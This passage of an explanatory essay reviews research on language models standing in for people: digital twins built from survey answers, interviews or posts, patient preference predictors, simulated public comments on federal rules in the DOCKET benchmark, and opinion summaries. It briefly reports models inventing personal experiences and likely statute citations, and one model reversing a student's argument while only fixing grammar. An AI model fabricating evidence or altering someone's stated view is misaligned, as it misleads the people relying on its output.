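On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

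| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Adding the hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over using demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

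They improved the correlation more. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built only from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from more information might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is still off by one point, but the second pair ranks the two people correctly. Twins like these could help someone find the people most likely to object to a plan, but they wouldn't be much use for predicting whether a given person objects.

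Averaging the twins' answers didn't solve the problem. On a typical question, the twins' average was 0.352 standard deviations from the human average, where a standard deviation (σ) measures how widely people's answers spread. The squared error is therefore about 0.12σ². If you ask n randomly chosen people instead, the expected squared error of their average is σ²/n, which is about 0.12σ² for eight people. So a study with hundreds of twins estimated the human average about as well as eight real people would have. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same error.

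To check whether the questions were just hard, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers about each person, along with other participants' answers to each question. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet they matched a version of this model trained on about 180 people. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the record, since a person's scores on personality tests and money puzzles don't determine whether they will share an article. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do much better.

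### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from people. They call the first *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of a model given no information about anyone (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person each twin was modeled on (0.252). They call the second *stereotyping*, because the twins' answers were closer still to those of personas built from demographics alone (0.132). Human answers contain some randomness that no twin could match, so even very good twins would still differ somewhat from people.

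The twins showed *representation bias*, predicting more accurately for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They also showed *ideological biases*. Their answers expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive than the answers of the people they modeled.

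The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and to avoid common errors of reasoning, except those that are famous among psychologists. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins did this strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in their training data. A patient's twin with this fault might weigh the risks of an operation far more coolly than the patient would.

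### Two hours of conversation

Interviews gave better results. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads each transcript and answers as that person 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The table shows how often different methods exactly matched the person's own answer.

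| Method | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, but adding the interview raised accuracy by nine points. That is a large part of the possible improvement, since people matched their own earlier answers only about 80% of the time. A random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1% accuracy, almost as high as the whole transcript.

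The fuller twins were also more individual. With interviews and survey answers together, a twin agreed with its own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues had found. Several other distortions shrank by about half, but hyper-rationality didn't shrink. In economic games played for real money, none of the twins that Claude simulated predicted people's choices better than the sample average did.

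The two studies' correlations look even further apart, but they measure different things. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park and colleagues calculate correlation across questions for each person, while the Columbia team calculates it across people for each question. Suppose two night bus riders rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model gives both of them the same answers:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Model's answer for both |
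|---|---|---|---|
| Bus stops should be well lit | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| The bus should run every half hour | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Fares should go up | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The model's answers correlate above 0.9 with both Ana's and Ben's across questions, because nearly everyone likes lighting and dislikes higher fares. But the model can't tell Ana from Ben on any question, so it is useless for predicting how people differ. The personality results from Park and colleagues show the same effect. Twins given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73, but giving every person the average score would have produced the same average error.

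The survey results don't have this weakness, because they beat the most common answer by ten points or more. A likelier reason the studies' results differ is how closely the record matched the questions. The interviews covered family, work and politics, as does the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

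Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed homeowners for roughly half an hour about buying windows and doors, then predicted their reactions to advertisements that the interviews hadn't mentioned. Adding the interview and some personality scales to demographic data raised accuracy only from 0.726 to 0.742 in one group and from 0.731 to 0.743 in another, and the second gain could be chance. Predictions were better when the reasons people later gave for their reactions had already come up in the interview.

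That suggests a model should decline when a record contains nothing relevant. But Deng and colleagues could judge relevance only because they had each person's explanation of the answer they were trying to predict, which a doctor would not have.

### Answering as the profile

A model can also infer too much from what it knows about someone. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) created 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent.

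Among the real people, the facts in the profiles explained 19% of the variation in answers, and two people with the same profile often disagreed. Gemini's answers varied with the profile 3.2 times as much as people's did, and GPT-5-mini's varied 2.4 times as much. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*. Personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, had the most influence, and the models relied on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers hid the most influential fact, the next one usually took its place.

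Some of the failure to predict individuals was unavoidable, because even the best possible guesses from these profiles would often have been wrong. If a profile explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, the best possible guesses from it have a correlation of √R² with those answers. The profiles here explained 19.2% of the variation, so the maximum correlation was √0.192, or 0.44. The models reached 0.28 and 0.26, roughly 60% of that maximum.

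Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show how much real people with the same profile disagree. The model's repeated answers for one profile varied only 12% as much as real people's answers do after accounting for the profile. So if a doctor asks five times and gets "she would refuse" every time, that is very weak evidence about the patient.

### Twins made from everyday writing

Few patients have given a two-hour interview about their values, but most leave emails, messages and posts about other things. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and asked the models to complete a 60-question personality test as each person. They repeated the test without the posts to see what the posts had added.

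Giving the models a person's posts didn't consistently make their predictions more accurate. On openness to experience, when the models took one question at a time, the posts reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale but slightly increased the error of Gemma, a small open-weight model, from 0.47 to 0.49. GPT-4 was also much more accurate for open people, with an error of about 0.2 for the most open quarter and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Assuming that everyone is fairly open works well only for people who are. Giving the models more of a person's writing didn't steadily reduce the error either.

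The prompts sensibly let the models answer "NA" when the text was too short or uninformative, but Di Cursi and colleagues didn't compare results with and without this option, so the study doesn't show whether it reduced guessing. All four models were old, and 870 words of status updates is little evidence. Newer models with years of email might do better. The comparison with no text is still worth copying, because a model may give a plausible answer without using the person's writing.

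### What families get right

When a patient can't speak, a relative usually has to say what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. To test how well relatives do this, researchers describe medical situations to people who are well, ask what treatment they would want, and ask their relatives to predict the answers. The standard systematic review, by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), found that relatives and other surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites another study in which surrogates identified patients' wishes about taking part in research only a little over half the time, when random guessing on such yes-or-no questions would be right half the time.

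In 2014, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's treatment preferences from survey data on people with similar characteristics, such as age and religion. Critics objected that a patient's care shouldn't depend on what others of the same age and religion tend to want. Brian Earp and colleagues then suggested the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on one patient's emails, posts, health records and perhaps interviews.

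As of April 2026, they hadn't finished a prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they cite a related tool, built by another team with different machine-learning methods, that reached up to 70.6% accuracy. Surrogates reached 68%, but the patients and questions were different, so a gap of under three points is weak evidence about which is better.

They also hope that interviews like those of Park and colleagues could support a predictor with about 85% accuracy, which would be "much better than most human surrogates". But the 85% comes from an earlier version of that study and is the twins' score divided by how consistently people answered the questions themselves, whereas the surrogates' 68% is simply the share of answers they got right. The twins' comparable figure is now 69.4%, and it comes from questions about subjects such as politics and religion,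 not medical treatment.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that P4s would fail even if the technology improved. If the patient's record contains the relevant wish, the family should read it there. Otherwise, the model's answer is based only on general patterns, so it isn't really about the patient.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version, Alice had discussed a right-to-die case with a close friend a month before the crash and written that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly report that Alice wouldn't want life support. Her message is still better evidence, because her family can see that it was recent, serious and addressed to someone she trusted.

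In another version, Alice wrote nothing relevant. The model answers anyway, perhaps in her style, and her family can't tell that the answer came from the model's general training.

In the third version, which is the most realistic, Alice belonged for years to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from a paralysed person, and she repeated this view in many posts and messages. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, which she hid from her family. A fine-tuned model would probably give the older view because Alice wrote it more often, whereas a friend who knew about her doubts wouldn't weigh her views by how often she had stated them.

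As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever*. It would search the patient's writing and return relevant statements word for word, each with its date, context and a link to the source, sorted by whether they favour or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. A search for Alice's views on life support could also reveal an affair or a friend's secret to her family, so Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

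The retriever still involves some inference. Marchegiani's sample output lists an organ donor registration as evidence against life support, and a remark about faith in an email to new colleagues as evidence for it. Neither mentions life support, so a person or a model has to decide that they are relevant and which side they support. The advantage is that the family can see the remark about faith and decide that it means very little.

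### Can indirect evidence escape the dilemma?

*The Enduring Promise* came out a month before Marchegiani's article and answers earlier critics, but several of its replies apply here. It defends the P4 first by pointing to how badly the current system works. Relatives are often wrong, some patients have no relatives, and decades of effort have persuaded few people to write advance directives, documents that set out their wishes ahead of time. The paper also argues that if a fine-tuned model falls back on its general training, developers can change how strongly the patient's data influences it, and that doctors and families would use the model's prediction alongside everything else they know.

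Another reply is that a P4 could give reasons. It might explain that John wouldn't want to be kept alive because he said so on a certain day in 1990, in an email to a friend whose father had suffered a stroke. This would be useful mainly because the family could look for the email. A fine-tuned model can invent an email as easily as it can recall one, so someone has to search the record anyway, and a predictor needs a retriever if people are to check its reasons.

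The stronger reply is that most records fall between Marchegiani's two cases. A person may never have stated the wish but may have said things that make it more or less likely. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school. When the survey asked about having a supervisor at work, the model could infer that a full-time student probably didn't have one. If inferences like this explain part of the gain from interviews, a record without the wish can still make a model's guess better than a generic one.

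Marchegiani could object that this relies on a generalisation about students, and that patients deserve a decision based on their own values. But people also rely on generalisations. A daughter who infers that her mother would refuse surgery because her mother hated hospitals is combining a fact about her mother with a general belief about people who hate hospitals, so a rule against general knowledge would exclude the daughter's inference too.

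A better objection to the P4 is that the family could read the same passages and draw the inference themselves. This seems right to me, because a prediction is worth adding only if it is more accurate than what people conclude from reading the passages.

None of these studies made that comparison. Researchers could make it with healthy volunteers who share their messages and answer treatment questions. One group of relatives would predict the volunteers' answers from memory, another would also read passages retrieved from the messages, and a third would see the passages and the model's prediction.

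Indirect evidence can therefore resolve the dilemma, but only if the model shows the passages it used, so it helps little with a fine-tuned model whose sources nobody can trace.

There is also some doubt about what a P4 should predict. Its designers say it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of a fear of needles. This may be kinder to the patient, but it makes the tool harder to test, because a wrong prediction can always be defended as reflecting the patient's deeper values.

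### Quote, predict or decline

In medical ethics, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, surrogates should first follow wishes the patient expressed, then wishes they can presume from the patient's values and past choices, and then the patient's best interests if neither is available. An advance directive ranks above a prediction partly because it is the patient's own decision and not just evidence of what the patient would decide.

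A model can follow a similar order:

1. If the person addressed this question, quote them, with the date, the occasion and anything they said that points the other way.
2. If they didn't, but their words or choices make one answer more likely, predict it. Show the passages and explain what could make the prediction wrong.
3. If nothing in the record bears on the question, decline to say what the person would want.

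Suppose Ruth, who is 74, has had a severe stroke and can't communicate. She left no advance directive. Her doctor gives a model four texts:

- An email to her daughter in March 2025, after visiting a friend with dementia: "If I ever stop knowing who you are, no feeding tube."
- A message to a friend in June 2024, after a hip operation: "Six awful weeks, but I'd do it again to get back to the garden."
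- A Facebook comment from 2016: "Shoot me if I end up in a home, ha ha."
- Her daughter's recollection from this week: "Mum always hated hospitals."

The doctor first asks whether Ruth would want a feeding tube. The model should quote the email and mention the visit that prompted it. It shouldn't shorten the email to "Ruth refuses feeding tubes", because she set a condition, and the doctors have to judge whether she is likely to recognise her daughter again.

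Next, the doctor asks about an operation that would mean months of hard rehabilitation. Ruth never discussed it, but two of the texts are relevant, so the model can make a prediction:

> I found nothing from Ruth about this operation. In June 2024 she said she would repeat a hip operation to get back to her garden, so she would probably accept this one if it gave her a good chance of doing that. But this operation is riskier, and her daughter remembers that she hated hospitals. If she is more likely to end up in a care home, I can't tell what she would choose, because her 2016 comment about homes was a joke.

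The model shouldn't add "80% likely" to a prediction unless someone has checked that its 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. The doctor can also ask the same question with Ruth's texts removed. If the answer stays the same, the prediction may rest mainly on what patients in general choose. The doctor should know this, though the prediction could still be right, since Ruth may be a typical patient.

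Finally, the doctor asks whether Ruth would join a trial of an experimental stroke drug. Nothing in the four texts suggests that she would want to help others, though a model could easily write a moving paragraph about a gardener who would. The model should decline to predict and suggest asking her daughter whether Ruth ever gave blood or took part in a study. If her daughter doesn't know, the people responsible for Ruth's care have to decide without a prediction of what she would have wanted.

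## Arguing a group's case on a proposed rule

US federal agencies publish both their proposed rules and the comments people send in about them. Researchers can ask a model what unions, companies or private citizens would say about a proposal, then compare its answer with what they actually wrote. This is a better test than a prediction about Ruth, which nobody can check against her own answer.

Lawyers call this procedure *notice and comment*, and it dates from 1946. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, published online by the National Archives, usually requires an agency to publish a proposal, let "interested persons" submit written "data, views, or arguments", and consider these before it adopts a rule. The law exempts some subjects, including foreign affairs, grants and contracts, and an agency can skip the procedure for good cause. People typically get at least 30 days to respond, according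 to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, and courts expect agencies to answer significant comments.

A useful comment can be very specific. The Department of Transportation once proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded or unloaded their wheelchairs. One commenter said airlines should have to tell passengers when a wheelchair was *not* loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair is on board. The comment may not have caused the change, but a good proxy would need to find points like it.

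### Turning comments into claims

In 2026, Spangher and colleagues released DOCKET, a collection of 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The researchers haven't yet analyzed the 30.6 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission. Most of their analysis uses about 8.3 million comments with usable text from the main government website.

A language model split each proposed rule into *provisions*, such as individual requirements or prohibitions, and each comment into *claims*. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union submitted a comment objecting to a Department of Homeland Security proposal to exempt its records on "insider threats" from parts of a privacy law. The model split this comment into five claims. One was that the exemption could stop employees from seeing or correcting their own records.

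The next step was to match each claim to the provision it addressed. Embeddings found likely pairs, a small trained model discarded the poor ones, and gpt-5-mini made the final decision. At first, gpt-5-mini agreed with only 67% of known matches because it often classified an objection to a provision as being about something else. Adding an instruction that objecting to a provision counts as addressing it raised agreement to 96%.

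DOCKET also groups near-identical comments, so a batch of about 98,000 on national monuments counts once. This keeps campaigns from outweighing all other comments, but it means DOCKET's claims show the variety of arguments people made, not how many people agreed with each.

The groups worried about different things:

| Group | Most common main concern | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Legal authority, 67% | Economic costs and benefits, 13% |
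| Industry | Economic costs and benefits, 63% | Scientific evidence, 15% |
| Labor unions | Safety, 39% | Economic costs and benefits, 30% |
| Advocacy groups | Environment, 44% | Public health, 11% |
| Individuals | Environment, 35% | Public health, 20% |

The groups' concerns differ partly because they comment on different rules. On a scale where 0 means two groups have identical concerns, the average difference was 0.42 across rulemakings but only 0.18 within the same one. The 0.18 may be a little high, because some groups had as few as five claims in a rulemaking, and samples that small differ by chance.

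Comments are also an imperfect record of what a group wants. Individuals sent about 7.7 million of the comments in DOCKET and industry sent 164,000, but unions sent only about 5,500. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 36 EPA rulemakings and concluded that organisations and individuals tend to contest different rules and different requirements within them. This finding is tentative because they had to guess from comment titles which comments came from organisations. A 200-page proposal can contain hundreds of requirements, and a worker has to find the one that affects them, understand it and write in before their objection is recorded. A model could therefore reproduce every comment in the file and still miss the views of workers who didn't write in.

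### What the benchmark measures

Spangher and colleagues tested five models on 558 rulemakings. Each model received a numbered list summarising the provisions and had to predict the claims commenters would make about them. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, compared each predicted claim with the three most similar human claims and counted a match only if one of them made the same point.

Two scores summarise the result:

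precision = model claims that match a human claim ÷ all model claims

recall = human claims that match a model claim ÷ all human claims

Suppose people make ten claims about a rule on night vans and a model makes eight. Two of the model's claims match claims the people made, and those two cover three of the people's ten. Precision is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, and recall is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

Now suppose the model writes 32 claims of the same quality. Eight of them match the people's claims, covering six of the ten. Precision is still 25%, but recall has doubled to 60%. A model can therefore raise its recall just by writing more claims.

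The researchers also had the models write full comments, and scored two other things in the same way. *Framing* is the type of argument, such as an appeal to what Congress intended, and *style* covers features such as citing market trends. With a plain prompt, the scores were:

| Model | Claim precision | Claim recall | Framing precision | Style precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 21% | 27% | 72% | 65% |
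| gpt-5-mini | 20% | 40% | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 38% | 82% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30% | 33% | 73% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 35% | 73% | 69% |

GPT-5 had the best framing and style but the lowest claim precision. The prompt asked for a comment on renewable fuel targets like one from a real member of the public. GPT-5's response reads like one, written as "a Midwestern small-business owner" with a delivery fleet and citing a laboratory's estimates of greenhouse gas savings.

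The gap between style and substance is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Framing is easier to match because a description like "appeals to what Congress intended" fits many more comments than a claim like "small manufacturers need more than 30 days to comply." The judge also compared framing and style with every type found in a rulemaking, but each claim with only three others.

There is also no human score to compare with the 20%, and people often make points that nobody else makes. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five companies with people who had written for New York Times debates. Only about 35% of the human writers' main arguments overlapped with another writer's in the same debate. The models' arguments were more typical by this measure, since 77% of them overlapped with at least one human's when the models were given a plain prompt.

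The models were more likely to miss unusual arguments. When Kim and colleagues asked for as much variety as possible, each model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made. A group's case often depends on an unusual argument, because its members know something that others don't.

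In DOCKET, the models also failed to predict which provisions people would care about. They commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a rulemaking, while people commented on 46%. About 47% of the provisions gpt-5-mini picked had also drawn human comments, roughly the share expected from picking at random. It typically made around 46 claims, whether people had made three claims or thousands. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they numbered every provision and asked for as many claims as real commenters would submit.

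### Changing a rule instead of opposing it

The models' claims contained different requests and reasons from people's claims. The table compares gpt-5-mini's claims with those of human commenters in the same 558 rulemakings.

| Share of claims that | gpt-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Advise modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
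| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or lacks detail about how it will work. People who want an agency to drop a proposal don't usually ask for clearer wording.

The model also expressed support much less often than people did, so its lower rate of opposition doesn't mean it was simply friendlier to the government. The prompt may be partly responsible here too. Its instruction to make "a concrete point about a specific provision" encourages proposing an amendment, and it included summaries of the provisions but not the agency's reasons for them. But the human claims in the comparison also addressed specific provisions, and 30% of them still expressed opposition.

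Other studies, using different tasks, have also found that models take more moderate positions than people. In New York Times debates with two clear sides, Kim and colleagues found that 76.1% of the human writers took a strong position, while 63.4% of the models' essays did. The newspaper had invited those writers, perhaps because they had strong views, so ordinary people might be closer to the models.

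Using a model can also make people's own writing more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*). Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some heavy users may have had no strong opinion to begin with.

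The same researchers avoided that problem by giving models finished essays to edit. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages didn't outweigh their disadvantages. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason. A union member who asks a model to tidy a comment should check that it still makes the same argument.

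### Adding personas and retrieval

A natural remedy is to tell the model whom to speak for. Spangher and colleagues ran each model seven more times per rulemaking, once for each type of commenter, and pooled the results. For the union persona, for instance, they told the model to focus on worker safety, job protection and fair labor standards, and to cite experience on the job.

With personas, recall rose by 12 to 27 percentage points, but precision never rose by more than about 2. Four of the five models gained recall mostly because they wrote three to six times as many claims, as in the example of the 32 claims. The exception, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about half as many claims and still gained 12 points of recall, perhaps because seven separate roles led it to repeat itself less.

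Personas did very little to help the model recover a particular group's arguments. A persona's claims matched the real claims of its own group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and matched those of other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. Personas did change which side the model took, so a persona could make the model more or less likely to agree with unions without making it raise the points that unions raise.

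Invented personal experience can sound convincing in a full comment. Writing as an individual about the same fuel rule, gpt-5-mini described a biodiesel plant that had cut its shifts and added, about friends and cousins who don't exist, "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town." The model rarely included personal experience when it listed claims, but it supplied plenty when asked to write in a personal voice.

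More guidance from a real person doesn't fully solve this either. Kim and colleagues gave models each writer's main argument, background and tone, and had them supply the supporting reasons. Among essays that shared a main argument, 18.4% of a model's reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of people's. People cited particular cases, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while the models' essays more often referred to "research" in general or proposed something every side could accept.

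Retrieval worked somewhat better for GPT-5. Spangher and colleagues collected facts from real comments on other rules and gave the model three relevant ones at a time. GPT-5's claim precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, and the share of its chosen provisions that people had also commented on rose from 47% to 69%. But its recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%. Retrieval seems to have made GPT-5 more selective, so it left out more of what people had said. For gpt-5-mini, precision rose by less than 2 points.

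The researchers conclude that models need information more than instructions. I think they are probably right, but this experiment tested only one kind of information. The collection contained laws, studies and published figures, and deliberately excluded opinions and personal details, so a model couldn't have learned from it what unions' members had seen at work. A better test would retrieve a union's own comments on earlier rules.

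In one experiment, people cited a statute in 15.9% of their claims and models did so in 1.0%. Telling a model to argue like a lawyer raised its rate to 85.8%, but the researchers suspect that it invented many of the citations. When the model was given retrieved evidence, the rate was 26.4%, and the citations came from real comments.

### Which groups the models agreed with

A model can raise the same issue as a union and argue the other side. For pairs of claims about the same point, Spangher and colleagues calculated

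agreement = pairs on the same side ÷ (pairs on the same side + pairs on opposite sides)

Only 21% to 33% of the models' claims lined up with a human claim closely enough to count. The results with a plain prompt were:

| Model | Government | Industry | Individuals | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 68% | 59% | 57% | 38% |
| gpt-5-mini | 65% | 60% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 63% | 61% |
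| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 44% | 41% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 46% |

Every model agreed most with industry or with government, which here means public bodies that sent in comments, such as state agencies, not the agency proposing the rule. Four of the five models agreed least with unions, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed least with expert organisations, at 40%.

The gap between unions and other groups is partly due to subject matter. Three quarters of the unions' claims in these rulemakings were about safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and models tended to oppose safety claims more than economic or procedural ones. Adjusting for this removed about half of the gap. Models also hedged more with unions, arguing both for and against 33% of their points, compared with 17% of other groups' points.

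The plain prompt may have contributed to the low agreement with unions, because its instruction to consider "industry, advocacy groups, individuals, and legal experts" left unions out. But the personas included a union, and the pooled results still showed low agreement with unions for most models.

It is less clear that models treat unions worse than people do. The study's main text claims that they do, but the evidence in its appendix suggests otherwise. Within the same rulemaking, commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time and with unions 67% of the time, though the 67% comes from only six pairs and could easily be far off. In a larger comparison, people's claims about other rules from the same agency agreed with unions' claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time.

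Unions' positions are therefore unpopular with other commenters too, and the models may just be taking the typical commenter's side. That could be accurate for predicting comments in general, but it is a failure when the model is supposed to argue the union's case.

The percentages also depend on which model judged the pairs. Four other models rechecked a sample and confirmed only 18% to 33% of the pairs that gpt-4o-mini had labelled as opposing. For example, if gpt-4o-mini labelled 60 pairs as being on the same side and 40 as opposing, agreement would be 60%. If only 10 of those 40 were really opposed and the other 30 were left out, agreement would be 60 ÷ 70, or 86%. However, a person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with gpt-4o-mini on 87% of them.

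The finding that the tested models agreed less with unions than with other groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two other models rejudged all 1.13 million pairs, and both produced the same result for unions. Their judgments differed on which tested model agreed with people most, so that ranking is unreliable.

The newest model in the benchmark, GPT-5, is now more than a year old, and the researchers ran it at a low reasoning setting. Its agreement with unions was 7 points below its agreement with industry, compared with 21 points for gpt-4o-mini, so newer models may have a smaller gap or none. But GPT-5 was no better than gpt-4o-mini at making claims that people had actually made, and the essays from Kim and colleagues suggest that more recent models still used a narrow range of arguments.

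### A correction about unions

An earlier version of the DOCKET study measured something else, which it called *representation lift*. This was meant to show whose claims the models reproduced most:

lift = group's share of matched claims ÷ group's share of all comments

Spangher and colleagues later found that unions could have a high lift even when a model ignored them. A lift of 2 therefore does not necessarily mean that a group's claims appeared twice as often as they should.

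Suppose each comment contains one claim. A small rulemaking has 20 claims, half of them from unions, and a large one has 180, none from unions. A model writes the same amount about each rulemaking and matches ten claims in each, regardless of who made them. About five of its 20 matches will be union claims, or 25%. Unions made only 10 of the 200 claims, or 5%, so their lift is 25 ÷ 5 = 5. The model appears to favour unions fivefold, but only because it covered a larger share of the claims in the small rulemaking.

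The same thing happened with the real data, because unions often commented on small aviation and workplace-safety rules. Within each rulemaking, the researchers shuffled the labels showing which group had made each claim, and unions still had a lift of 2.75.

The corrected lift divides each group's matches by the number expected by chance in that rulemaking. In the example, unions got five of the ten matches in the small rulemaking, and chance would also give them five, so their lift is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Across all the models, with and without personas, the corrected lift for every group was between 0.97 and 1.04. Errors in the matching would move these figures towards 1, so a small bias could remain, but a large one is unlikely.

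So with a plain prompt, the models left out most of what people in general had said, not unions' claims in particular, and when they did raise a union's point, they were less likely to take the union's side.

### Checking the case behind the voice

Suppose the council's official asks a model to put the bus drivers' case against the night vans, and it writes:

> After twenty years on the night route, I know what this service means to people. I urge the council to clarify the vans' maintenance schedule and allow a longer transition period.

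The model's comment sounds like a driver wrote it, but its only requests are for a clearer schedule and more time. Suppose the drivers' union has put out a leaflet saying that van drivers would be alone with passengers after the control room closes at one in the morning, and that the council should drop the plan. The model's comment leaves out both the danger and the demand to drop the plan.

The official can catch this by asking the model for a list of claims before any prose. Each claim should come with the passage in the union's own documents that supports it and a note of whether the union wants the plan changed or withdrawn. Claims without a supporting passage are the model's suggestions. They may be good, but the official shouldn't attribute them to the drivers. The official should then show the list to a driver, who can say what is missing. Asking the model to sound more like a driver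 would only make the omission harder to notice.

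## Merging many people's views into one account

No councillor will read every text about the night bus, so somebody has to summarize them in a page or two. Even a model that reads each text correctly can reduce the riders' reasons to one opinion in the summary, or omit an objection that only three people raised. An official could also run a discussion of the plan among simulated riders and report their final views, but this raises different problems.

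### Whether people find their own view in a summary

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested summaries by asking people to look for their own opinions in them. They collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these 3,000 opinions.

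Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six to each. They first wrote their own view on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected that view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The judges' own opinions weren't in the batch the model had summarised, so a low rating sometimes meant only that nobody in the batch shared the judge's view.

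Developers often use a model instead of human judges to rate summaries. When Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries as people, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. Showing GPT-5 five rated examples raised its correlation to 0.42 on whether a summary reflected someone's view, but its correlation on informativeness was only 0.12.

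The researchers then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 3,600 of the human judgments. On the remaining 900, its ratings correlated with people's at between 0.42 and 0.50, depending on the criterion. No judge could reach 1, because two people with the same opinion can rate a summary differently. Still, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

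The trained judge did much worse on two questions it had not seen in training, about phones in schools and flexible working. Its rank correlations fell from 0.38–0.49 to 0.05–0.23, so a council could not rely on it for a new question about a bus.

### How much minority views lose

Zhu and colleagues used the trained judge to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

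An average like this can hide a neglected minority. If a summary scored 0.65 with 88 people and 0.35 with the other 12, it would still average 0.61.

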